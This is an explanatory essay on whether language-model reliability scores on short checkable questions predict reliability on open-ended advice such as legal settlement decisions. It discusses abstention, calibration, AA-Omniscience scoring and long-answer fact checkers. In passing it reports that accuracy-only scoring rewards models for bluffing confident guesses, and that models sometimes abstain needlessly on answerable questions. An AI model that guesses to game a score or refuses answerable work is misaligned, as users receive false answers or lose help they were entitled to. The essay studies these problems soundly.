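# Do AI reliability results on checkable questions carry over to open-ended, high-stakes ones?

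## What reliability tests measure and what users want to know

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state false things with complete confidence. To measure how often, researchers run reliability tests, in which they ask a model many questions, compare its answers with an answer key, and count the errors. Most of the questions have short, undisputed answers. People also ask the same models for advice, analysis and judgment, where no answer key exists, and it is unclear how well the test results predict reliability on those requests.

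Suppose a lawyer asks a model two questions. The first is what year a state supreme court decided a certain case. The model answers 1994, and the lawyer can check this in a law report. The second is whether a client should accept the other side's offer of $80,000 to settle. The model writes a page recommending that the client refuse. The lawyer can't look up whether this advice is right, and two experienced litigators might disagree about it. If the client follows it, a trial a year or two later will show only what one jury did with one case. Suppose also that the model gets 95% of questions like the first one right. The lawyer would like to know how well that figure predicts the quality of its settlement advice.

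### Error, abstention and calibration

For questions with a single right answer, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts responses into accurate answers, errors and abstentions. If a model gets 70 of 100 court-year questions right, gets 20 wrong and replies "I don't know" to 10, its error rate is 20% of all the questions, or 22% of the 90 it tried to answer. Writers use "hallucination rate" for either figure and for several others, so a reported rate means little unless they state what they divided by.

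Abstention means declining to answer, or to assert a particular claim, because of insufficient knowledge. OpenAI reported results for two of its models, both now old, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. Counting only right answers puts o4-mini two points ahead, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, partly blame this kind of scoring for hallucinations. Under it, a model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. A model that declined every question would have an error rate of zero, so abstention isn't good in itself.

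A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 50 answers with 80% confidence and 40 are correct, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are correct, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but no help in predicting the tosses. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a small model that can't understand Māori. It can simply say so when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model that understands some Māori has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

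A model can also be wrong without appearing to guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a study of short factual answers, notes that models can reproduce common human misconceptions, and that methods which look for disagreement among several generated answers can miss a mistake the model makes consistently. This seems likely to matter more when a model gives advice than when it gives dates. If most lawyers hold a mistaken belief about juries, a model that learned from their writing may repeat it confidently on every attempt.

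Anyone can count how often a model says "I don't know", but measuring its error and calibration, or judging whether an abstention was warranted, requires knowing the correct answers.

### Long, hard to check, or disputed

A checkable question has an answer that someone can mark right or wrong against an agreed key, a proof or a test. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, and competent experts may disagree about them. Some people say the difference is that open-ended answers are longer, others that they are harder to check, and others that they are matters of opinion. Each of these properties can occur without the others.

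A very long answer can still be easy to check. A mathematical proof can run to ten thousand lines, but if its author writes it in the formal language of a proof-checking program, a computer can verify every step. Mathematicians then have no reason to dispute the proof, though they may disagree about whether the theorem is interesting.

A question with a short, indisputable answer can still be hard to check. OpenAI describes asking a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of OpenAI's researchers, and getting three different dates, all wrong. A stranger without access to records would have had trouble telling whether any of them was right.

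People can reasonably disagree even on questions that take a second and need only a word or two, such as what a photograph shows. ImageNet, a large collection that researchers long used to test image recognition, gives each picture one label. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of the pictures have several plausible labels. A photo of a dog on a street, for example, might reasonably be labeled with the dog's breed or "street sign". Sensible people will choose differently, and a grader with a one-label key will mark some of them wrong.

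A short answer doesn't show that a question is checkable. "Do animals have rights?" can be answered in one word, but philosophers have long disagreed about the answer. Rewriting a contested question as multiple choice doesn't resolve the disagreement either.

The settlement question usually has all three properties, and each calls for a different response. A tester can break a long answer into atomic claims, meaning separately checkable statements, and mark each one. A tester can settle a date by checking the archive. But if experts who have seen all the evidence still disagree, more work won't produce an answer key.

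### What high stakes add

Settlement is a convenient case because researchers have partly measured how well humans do at it. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane, 2008) examined 2,054 California civil cases that went to trial or arbitration after the two sides failed to settle. It counted a "decision error" whenever a side's result was financially no better than the offer it had refused. Plaintiffs made such errors in 61.2% of cases, at a mean cost of $43,100, and defendants made them in 24.3% of cases, at a mean cost of $1.14 million. Although defendants erred less than half as often, their expected loss per case (error rate times mean cost) was about ten times as large, at about $277,300 compared with $26,400 for plaintiffs.

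Error rate alone would have ranked the defendants as the better decision-makers. When stakes are high, the few worst errors can outweigh all the rest, and tests often miss rare errors. If a model makes a ruinous mistake once in 1,000 answers, a 300-question test will miss it about 74% of the time.

The other problem is feedback. Most civil cases settle or end before trial, and Kiser and colleagues point out that decisions in settled cases can't be scored objectively because there is no trial outcome to compare them with. They warn that their results may not apply to those cases. Even when there is a verdict, it is a noisy measure of whether the decision was good. Suppose a client refuses $100,000 because she has a 60% chance of winning $250,000 and otherwise gets nothing. Refusing is worth $150,000 on average before costs, so it is a defensible choice, but it will be counted as an error 40%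 of the time. Kiser and colleagues say that their measure is a calculation and does not imply negligence.

The profession may not have learned much from the verdicts it did see. In samples that the same study drew at five-year intervals, neither side erred in 27.2% of cases in 1964 and 14.0% in 2004. The mix of cases reaching trial may have changed in that time, so this is weak evidence about skill. But it does suggest that long experience with occasional, late feedback doesn't guarantee good judgment, and a model's users will often get less feedback than that.

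### Level, ranking and pattern

The claim that a reliability result "carries over" to open-ended work could mean that the error rate stays the same (carry-over of level), that the order of the models stays the same (carry-over of ranking), or that errors fall in the same kinds of places (carry-over of pattern). A result can easily carry over in one of these senses but not the others. Suppose a law firm tests three models on short legal questions, and an all-knowing judge then marks their settlement advice. Recent law accounts for a fifth of the questions throughout. The figures are invented.

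| | Model A error rate | Model B error rate | Model C error rate | Share of errors that involve recent law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 9% | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| Advice, if only ranking carries over | 27% | 30% | 33% | 15% |
| Advice, if only level carries over | 11% | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Advice, if only pattern carries over | 33% | 30% | 27% | 60% |

If every model kept exactly its old error rate, the ranking would also stay the same. But if the rates stay only about the same, the ranking can reverse when the models are close together. In the third row, no rate moves by more than two points, yet the best model becomes the worst.

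Different decisions depend on different rows. A firm needs the ranking to choose which model to buy, and the level to decide whether a lawyer must read every answer before it goes out. If so, a lawyer with twenty minutes to check a ten-page memo needs the pattern to know where to look.

There is real evidence, at least for images, that models' rankings carry over to new tests better than their scores do. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a project that rebuilt ImageNet with new pictures, following the original collection method as closely as possible. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, but their ranking stayed the same. In another comparison, of 16 models on other image-sorting tasks, the ranking was almost unchanged. However, when experts supplied several acceptable labels per picture, the gains of one model over another shrank. These results are encouraging for someone choosing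 between models for a similar task, but all the comparisons were between tests with answer keys, which is a much smaller step than going from court years to settlement advice.

A test can also rank systems correctly by the quality of their drafts and still lead a buyer to the worse choice, because some errors are harder for reviewers to catch. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, imagines legal-research systems whose drafts go to a human reviewer. The high-scoring systems mostly fail by omitting an important precedent, which a reviewer can't detect from the draft alone. The low-scoring ones mostly fail by inventing citations, which any reviewer catches. As an illustration, suppose the strong system produces 10 defective memos in 100, of which reviewers catch 2, while the weak system produces 30, of which they catch 28. Clients then receive 8 defective memos from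 the strong system and 2 from the weak one.

### Why nobody can measure carry-over directly

To measure carry-over of level, a researcher has to compare the error rate on short questions with the error rate on open-ended ones. The error rate on short questions is easy to get, but the researcher can't calculate the other without knowing which pieces of settlement advice were wrong. If anyone could establish that reliably, the open-ended questions would be checkable too. Measuring carry-over of ranking or pattern has the same problem, because both are calculated from the same error counts.

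For questions without a checkable answer, testers usually rely on a panel of experts. The panel's marks show how often the model disagrees with the experts, which equals its error rate only if the experts are right. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones and concludes that performance on the fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically flawed "cannot be evaluated directly". Testers can partly get around this, for example by posing problems whose outcome they know and the model does not.

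Reviewers can check some parts of an open-ended answer. In a settlement memo, they can check the cited cases, the filing deadlines and the damages total, but not the judgments that tie these together, such as how much weight a hostile witness deserves or how a jury in that county tends to react.

More test questions of the same kind won't show whether a model is reliable on other kinds of tasks. Reynolds explains why with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It also fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", where an emerald is grue if it is examined before some future date and is green, or is first examined after that date and is blue. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for emeralds first examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on legal questions that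 come with the relevant text could mean that a model is good at legal reasoning, or that it is good at answering questions when given the relevant text. Another thousand such questions would fit both descriptions equally well. Separating them requires a case where they predict different results, such as a request that requires the model to find the current law.

Some people propose relying on carry-over anyway. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* presents Carl Shulman's plan to build several superintelligent systems with different ways of forming beliefs, see which does best on questions with verifiable answers, and give that one the unverifiable philosophical questions. The plan needs only the systems' ranking to carry over, not their level of reliability, so it assumes less than it seems to. An exchange on Forethought's newsletter discusses the worry that verifiable and unverifiable subjects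 may differ in ways that matter. One participant suggests reasoning about the differences and adjusting for them instead of extrapolating blindly. That seems right, but the adjustment is itself a judgment that nobody can check.

### Kane's extrapolation step

Specialists in educational testing faced the same inference long before language models existed. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, held that what one validates is an interpretation of a score and never the bare test, and that the interpretation is an argument whose steps each need support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to this framework, lists four steps. For the lawyer's model they would run as follows:

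- Scoring turns the answer "1994" into a mark.
- Generalisation goes from the court-year questions in the test to court-year questions at large.
- Extrapolation goes from there to real performance, here the settlement advice.
- Implications go from that to a decision, such as letting clients act on the advice.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions for generalisation: the test questions had no part in building the model, they are independent draws from one population, and there are enough of them. A developer can meet all three without establishing anything about extrapolation, which Kane describes as drawing conclusions about behaviour that differs in potentially important ways from the behaviour observed in the test. Kane says this relies on the assumption that the tester understands fairly well how the two are related.

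His own example illustrates such understanding. A college gives new students an algebra test and places those above a cutoff in calculus and the rest in a remedial course. The test may be multiple choice and taken in a single sitting, which is different from doing calculus. The college can still justify relying on the test, because students use algebra to solve calculus problems and because it can see after a term who passes. Settlement advice has less support of either kind. Knowing when courts decided cases is at most a small part of weighing an offer, and there is no equivalent of a final exam to show whether the advice was good.

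Kane saw no sharp line between generalisation and extrapolation, because testers hardly ever draw a random sample of the behaviour they care about. The useful question is therefore how much the intended use differs from the test. Reynolds suggests comparing the two on five points: the object (a bare model, or a product with a legal database and a human reviewer), the population of cases, the working conditions, the recorded outcome, and the period. If a model is tested on court years and then used to name presiding judges, little changes except the fact requested. Using it for settlement advice changes both the cases and the outcome, and in a law firm the other three points probably change as well. Describing all of these as "legal tasks" hides the differences.

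### The order of questions

Someone who has a reliability result and faces an open-ended decision can work through these questions in order. A bad answer to an early one usually makes the later ones pointless.

1. What did the testers count as an error, what did they divide by, and how did they treat abstentions?
2. How long are the answers in actual use? At one false claim in fifty, a memo with fifty claims contains one on average.
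3. Does the model still hold back when it lacks knowledge halfway through a long answer, or only when a short question gives it an easy chance to decline?
4. If people or other models graded open-ended answers, how often do those graders agree with each other, and does anything show that they are right when they agree?
5. Have qualified experts studied this kind of work, and did they find carry-over of level, of ranking or of pattern? Could the way the developer trained the model have improved the checkable answers and left the others behind?
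6. What would a serious error cost, how soon would anyone notice it, and how much human review does that justify?

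## Reading a short-answer reliability score

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, is a good example. The company publishes several scores from one set of answers, and the top model often differs from score to score.

### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of questions that each have one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number. A typical question asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in Loveless v. Diehl, which the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963. The answer is Faulkner County. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes the questions from facts in authoritative publications, then rewrites or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" could have several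 right answers, so the program changed it to ask for the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The original set had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, grouped into six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested each one on models from many labs to keep the set difficult. A model's absolute score is therefore a poor guide to its reliability outside the test. A model that gets 30% of these questions wrong will probably get far fewer of a lawyer's everyday factual questions wrong, because nobody picked those to be hard for language models. Jackson and colleagues also warn that their sorting of models into more and less reliable may not hold for questions of a different difficulty.

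Each model answers from memory, without documents or web search. Artificial Analysis instructs it to give only the answer and tells it that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades the response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the answer key gives 24.8. The grader marks "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If a model says it doesn't know who invented a thought experiment but names two philosophers who might have, the grader marks the response as not attempted, even when one of the two is right.

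### What each score is good for

The main score, which the company now calls the net score, is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Abstentions count as zero. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct, including abstentions. It is easy to confuse with the error rate when answering, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model tried to answer. The table shows all three for invented models that are each asked 1,000 questions and give no partially correct answers.

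| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 600 | 300 | 100 | 30 | 75% | 33.3% |
| Model B | 600 | 50 | 350 | 55 | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| Model C | 900 | 75 | 25 | 82.5 | 75% | 7.7% |

A and B have the same accuracy, but A guesses on most of the questions it can't answer, while B declines most of them. C is much more accurate than either. It has the same hallucination rate as A because it guesses just as often when it can't answer, but there are few such questions, so its error rate when answering is the same as B's.

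A lawyer deciding whether to believe an answer needs the error rate when answering, which is one in three for A and one in thirteen for B and C. The hallucination rate would badly mislead her about C. "C hallucinates 75% of the time" sounds as if three in four of its answers are false, when more than nine in ten are true.

The hallucination rate is useful to a firm that wants the model to search a legal database whenever its answer would be "I don't know". C would start a search on only 25 of the 100 questions where it needed one, while B would do so on 350 of 400. For a firm that plans to send answers out unchecked, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all questions is more useful, because it gives the rate of mistakes to expect. Per 1,000 requests, that is 300 mistakes from A, 50 from B and 75 from C.

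Plain accuracy is the right measure only when wrong guesses do almost no harm. A lawyer who wants possibly relevant cases and will look up every one loses little from a bad suggestion. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives coding as another example, since an attempt at a new feature can be useful even if it might not work.

In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. But suppose the questions are about filing deadlines, and a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good. If each error subtracts nine points, A scores −210, B scores 15 and C scores 22.5. If the penalty is above twelve points, B and C also fall below zero, and the lawyer would do better not to ask any of them. The ratio of harm to benefit depends on the user's situation, so no published score can include it.

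The hallucination rate is also flawed because it can rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 100 questions that it used to decline. It still gives 50 wrong answers, but the number of responses that aren't correct falls from 400 to 300, so its hallucination rate rises from 12.5% to 16.7%.

Real models show similar contrasts. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of the 36 models, 26%. But it got only 16% of the questions right, which implies that it got about 22% wrong, more than it got right. GPT-5 at its high setting got 39% right, the joint best, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies that it got about 49% wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with 36% right and about 31% wrong.

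### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

A test that counts only right answers rewards guessing. If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so the model should guess whenever *p* is above zero. Researchers at OpenAI proved that abstaining is never the best response on any such test, for any set of beliefs about the answer.

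If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). With a one-point penalty, as in the net score, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and to 90% with a nine-point penalty.

OpenAI's researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model scores responses from 1 to 10 against a rubric. Even there, the researchers thought "I don't know" might score lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. Tests that grade prose instead of short answers may therefore still reward bluffing.

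Kalai and colleagues tested a way to reduce wrong answers on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, using four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly) would therefore have rejected the change, even though it reduced every model's errors.

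The experiment shows that the incentive is real. It is less clear how much of the hallucination in deployed models this incentive explains, because developers don't choose models by accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimize test scores throughout development, including when they select data and algorithms. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure it.

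The choice of score can reverse a comparison. In the SimpleQA figures given earlier, o4-mini scores two points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, but its net score is −51, against −4. Scores also depend on the answer key. Haas and colleagues at Google found incorrect labels and redundant questions in SimpleQA, and in 2025 they released a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, *SimpleQA Verified*. Mistakes in the key matter most for the best models, because they account for a larger share of those models' few recorded errors.

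Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. AA-Omniscience states only that abstaining is better than being wrong, not by how much, so a model can't work out from the instructions that the confidence threshold for answering is 50%. A model that answers only when it is 80% sure follows the instructions but loses points by declining questions on which it is 60% sure. Some of the difference between two models' net scores may therefore come from how they interpret this one instruction.

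### From the 2025 launch to version 1.1

Scores rose quickly in the test's first year. The table gives the best result on each measure at launch, and then shortly before and soon after Artificial Analysis changed the questions in October 2026.

| | Highest net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions, November 2025 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
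| Original questions, 2026 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
| Version 1.1, late 2026 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

The first two rows use the same questions, so they give the fairer measure of progress. In November 2025, only three of the 36 models got more questions right than wrong. Less than a year later, the best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 44. Some of the rise could be due to developers training on 600 questions that the company had published, but those made up only a tenth of the set, so they can't account for most of it.

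Scores from version 1.1 are not directly comparable with earlier ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company cut the set to 3,000 questions, removing published questions and those that models had mostly mastered, adding new ones, and correcting others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models scored lower on the new set, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes to the change of questions and not to any decline in the models. Claude Fable 5.1's net score instead rose from 43 to 46. GPT-6 Astra had led it by one point on the old questions but wasn't among the top three on the new ones, so a one-point lead means very little.

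The new leaders resemble the invented models in the earlier table. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right with a net score of 46, which implies that it got about 22% wrong and had a hallucination rate of nearly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is the better choice for someone who will verify every answer, because it is right more often, while Carbon is better for someone who will rely on the answers unchecked.

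Other models had the lowest hallucination rates. The lowest on the original questions was 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that almost always declined when it couldn't give the right answer. A model can have a rate that low while answering very few questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on the new set but didn't make the top three on net score, so it must have got fewer than half of the questions right.

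### When the subject changes

Scores are very consistent within the test. Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. In Kane's terms, this is good evidence for generalization from the test's questions to others of the same kind, but not for extrapolation to anything else.

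A model's rank can change with the subject, even when the format, instructions and grader stay the same. In Jackson and colleagues' launch results, Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Chance probably explains some of these differences, because the overall leaders were within five points of one another. But if the best model for legal facts can differ from the best model for medical facts, a buyer shouldn't assume that the best model for legal facts also gives the best legal advice.

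A test of general ability couldn't replace a direct test of reliability either. Jackson and colleagues compared the AA-Omniscience results with the company's Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on that index but hallucinated too often to do well on AA-Omniscience, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better on factual questions than its general ability suggested. Among models whose size is public, larger ones answered more questions correctly but weren't consistently better at declining questions they couldn't answer correctly.

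### Abstention depends on the question

A model that declined 35% of the questions in one test is not necessarily cautious everywhere. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the same model can be very cautious on one kind of question and hardly ever abstain on another.

Three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) answered 500 questions from each of two sets of true/false logic problems and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Every question had a definite answer. The models answered each question once with only the normal options and once with "Unknown" added.

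On the true/false problems, the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. The abstention rate ranged from 15.4% to 69.4%, depending on the model and the problem set. On the multiple-choice questions, it ranged from 0.2% to 7.4%, and accuracy fell by only 1.2 points.

The true/false format alone doesn't explain why models are more cautious on true/false questions. When Ling and colleagues presented the same logic problems with the options labeled A, B and C, abstention changed by at most 6.3 points. The two groups of questions also differ in content. The true/false problems ask whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, while the multiple-choice questions mostly come from science, medical and general-knowledge exams.

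Difficulty doesn't explain the gap either. On LogiQA, a multiple-choice set of reasoning problems from civil-service exams, GPT-5.4-nano got only 51% right without the "Unknown" option, yet chose that option on just 5.6% when it could. On one of the true/false sets, it got 62% right without the option and abstained on 69% with it. It abstained far more on the set where it scored higher, although guessing is also easier when there are only two options.

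Ling and colleagues took the problems on which the models had abstained and asked them again without "Unknown" as an option, and the models got 66% right. Ling and colleagues call the abstentions a bias and not an inability, but random guessing would get 50%. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 66% means that it knew the answer to about 32% of these problems. On that estimate, roughly a third of the abstentions were unnecessary, and the rest could have been justified.

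Other results suggest that the models were partly copying a pattern. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". But the models' choices also depended on whether the problem was answerable. They chose "Unknown" on 85% of the problems that couldn't be settled from the premises, compared with 34.5% of the answerable ones.

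The three main models are small, fast versions. In a separate comparison of open models, training to follow instructions greatly increased abstention in the smaller ones but hardly changed it in the largest. The strongest current models may therefore behave more consistently. Still, an abstention rate measures how a model responds to a particular kind of question under particular instructions. A lawyer who asks for settlement advice is unlikely to offer an "Unknown" option or to mention that a wrong answer is worse than no answer. None of these tests measures whether the model would then hold back partway through a long memo.

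### Easy questions are not always safe

Checking the hard parts first has been a poor rule for language models. People usually check a colleague's work this way because a person is most likely to go wrong on the hard parts. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou et al., Nature, 2024) compared several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but no level of difficulty was low enough for a user to assume that the answers were right. The later models also more often gave a plausible wrong answer where earlier ones had avoided the question.

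Those models are now old, and so is this example from 2025. OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". It answered two or three every time, although the correct answer is one.

There is less direct evidence about recent models. AA-Omniscience can't show whether they are reliable on easy questions, because nearly all of its questions are hard for people. The logic problems that Ling and colleagues used are more useful here, since some need only a step or two of reasoning and others need up to twenty. Abstention rose with the number of steps, with a modest correlation of 0.32, but it could still exceed 20% on problems that needed one to three steps. However, the number of steps is only a rough measure of human difficulty, and unnecessary abstentions aren't the same as errors. It is still unclear whether the strongest models of late 2026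 have a range of easy questions on which they hardly ever fail.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some differences between what is hard for people and what is hard for models to persist. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplified assumptions, a model that has had only its initial training on text will hallucinate at a rate at least as high as the share of facts that appeared exactly once in that text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach it to abstain, and web search can supply some missing facts, but a fact is hard for the model because it rarely appears in writing.

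What makes a fact hard for a model can be very different from what makes it hard for a person. A famous doctrine that law students struggle with may appear in thousands of documents, while a county court's rule about the color of a brief's cover may appear on one web page, even though every clerk there knows it. A lawyer who checks only the parts of a model's answer that she finds difficult could miss a mistake about the cover.

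## From single facts to long answers

A settlement memo might name the judge, give the dates of three earlier verdicts, cite six cases and add up the medical bills before it reaches any advice. Each of these facts could be tested with a short-answer question. A lawyer who knows how a model does on such questions might expect the same error rate when it puts forty such facts into one memo. To test this, researchers first need a way to score prose that has no answer key.

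### Scoring a long answer

Most researchers use some version of this procedure:

1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. "The court decided the case in 1994 and awarded $90,000" becomes one claim about the date and one about the award.
2. The model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "the case" with the case's name.
3. A program searches an encyclopedia or the web for evidence about each claim.
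4. A language model reads the evidence and marks the claim as supported or unsupported.
5. The researchers count. The share of claims with support is the answer's factual precision, and many writers call the remainder its hallucination rate.

FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues released in 2023, scores biographies by checking each claim against Wikipedia, but it leaves out the second step. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a model's biography of Lanny Flaherty that included the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore counted this as an error because Flaherty's Wikipedia page doesn't mention it. If the claim had said only that Hackford directed "the film", the checker couldn't have identified the film.

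Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024. They released LongFact, a set of questions that require detailed answers about particular things, such as people and places, or about broad concepts. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards those it classifies as irrelevant, and by default runs five Google searches for each remaining claim. VeriScore, also from 2024, checks only verifiable claims.

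Zhao and colleagues compared the checkers with three human annotators, who had full internet access and judged 786 claims from biographies. They treated the majority verdict as the truth. FActScore agreed with it on 70% of claims and SAFE on 84%. Their own checker, which tries Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if that fails, agreed on 89%. It also took about 7 minutes per answer, compared with 28 for SAFE.

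Even the best of these checkers disagreed with people on 11% of claims, more than the error rate many long-answer tests report. A comparison between two sets of answers can still be sound if the checker makes similar mistakes on both, but a single figure such as "5% of claims are false" deserves less trust.

### What the count leaves out

A legal memo in which every claim is true can still be bad advice. It might omit that the client's main witness has moved abroad and won't testify. It might spend a page on a $2,000 dispute over physiotherapy bills and one line on a law that caps the damages. Or it might correctly report that plaintiffs won seven of the last ten similar trials in the county, and conclude that this client has a 70% chance of winning, although those plaintiffs had eyewitnesses and she has none. A claim-by-claim check can't catch the omission, because the memo has no sentence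 about the witness to check. It gives a claim about the cap the same weight as a claim about the physiotherapy bills. It may catch the bad inference, but only if the checker treats the 70% as a claim and finds evidence against it.

An answer can also score 100% on precision by giving one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore added recall, which credits supported claims up to a target number. This penalizes answers with few claims, but forty true claims about unimportant matters count as much toward the target as the forty the client needs.

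Other testers use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include. A rubric can catch omissions, but it tends to favor long answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria in HealthBench Professional, which tests how well models help clinicians. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.5 averaged 3,818 characters per answer, so the adjustment cut its score from 57.2 to 51.8.

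These checkers also cannot grade judgments, such as the recommendation to refuse an offer. Zhao and colleagues chose biographies and factual descriptions for their experiments because such texts contain few subjective or debatable claims.

### The same facts, alone and together

A model might answer a question correctly on its own and still get the same fact wrong in a longer answer. Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. Their question set, SLAQ, covers 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages they sampled and half from the least-viewed. A language model wrote five short factual questions on each topic and one long request for all five facts, and the researchers checked every question by hand. Sixteen models then answered the short questions one at a time and, separately, the long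 requests. All were open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by commercial standards.

Islam and colleagues counted a fact as consistent if the model got it right both times or wrong both times, even if the two wrong answers differed. If a model dated a war to 264–243 BCE in one answer and 264–241 AD in the other, the fact counted as consistent because both answers were wrong (the correct dates are 264–241 BCE). Nearly every model was consistent on 73% to 78% of the facts.

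Most of the agreement came from facts that the models got wrong both times. Suppose that out of 100 facts, a model gets 25 right both ways, 50 wrong both ways, 15 right only when asked about each alone, and 10 right only in the long answer. These figures are invented but fit the reported ranges. The model is 75% consistent, but a user who tested it on short questions would find it right on 40 facts, and it would then miss 15 of those, more than a third, in the long answer.

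Overall accuracy was mostly between 30% and 50% in both formats. It was higher for the short questions in every model except the two smallest, which did badly on both.

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Right and wrong answers also came in runs. After four right answers in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. After three wrong answers in a row, accuracy fell from 45% to 24%.

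Islam and colleagues think that handling several requests places a growing load on the model, and that errors lead to more errors. Both patterns could have simpler explanations. The model that wrote the questions may have started with the central facts of each article and ended with minor details, which would make the fifth question harder even when asked alone. Comparing the short answers by position would show whether this happened, but the main results give positions only for the long answers. The runs of right or wrong answers could occur because the model is more accurate on some topics than others. If it gets four facts right about a topic, it will probably get the fifth right too, even if no answer influences the next.

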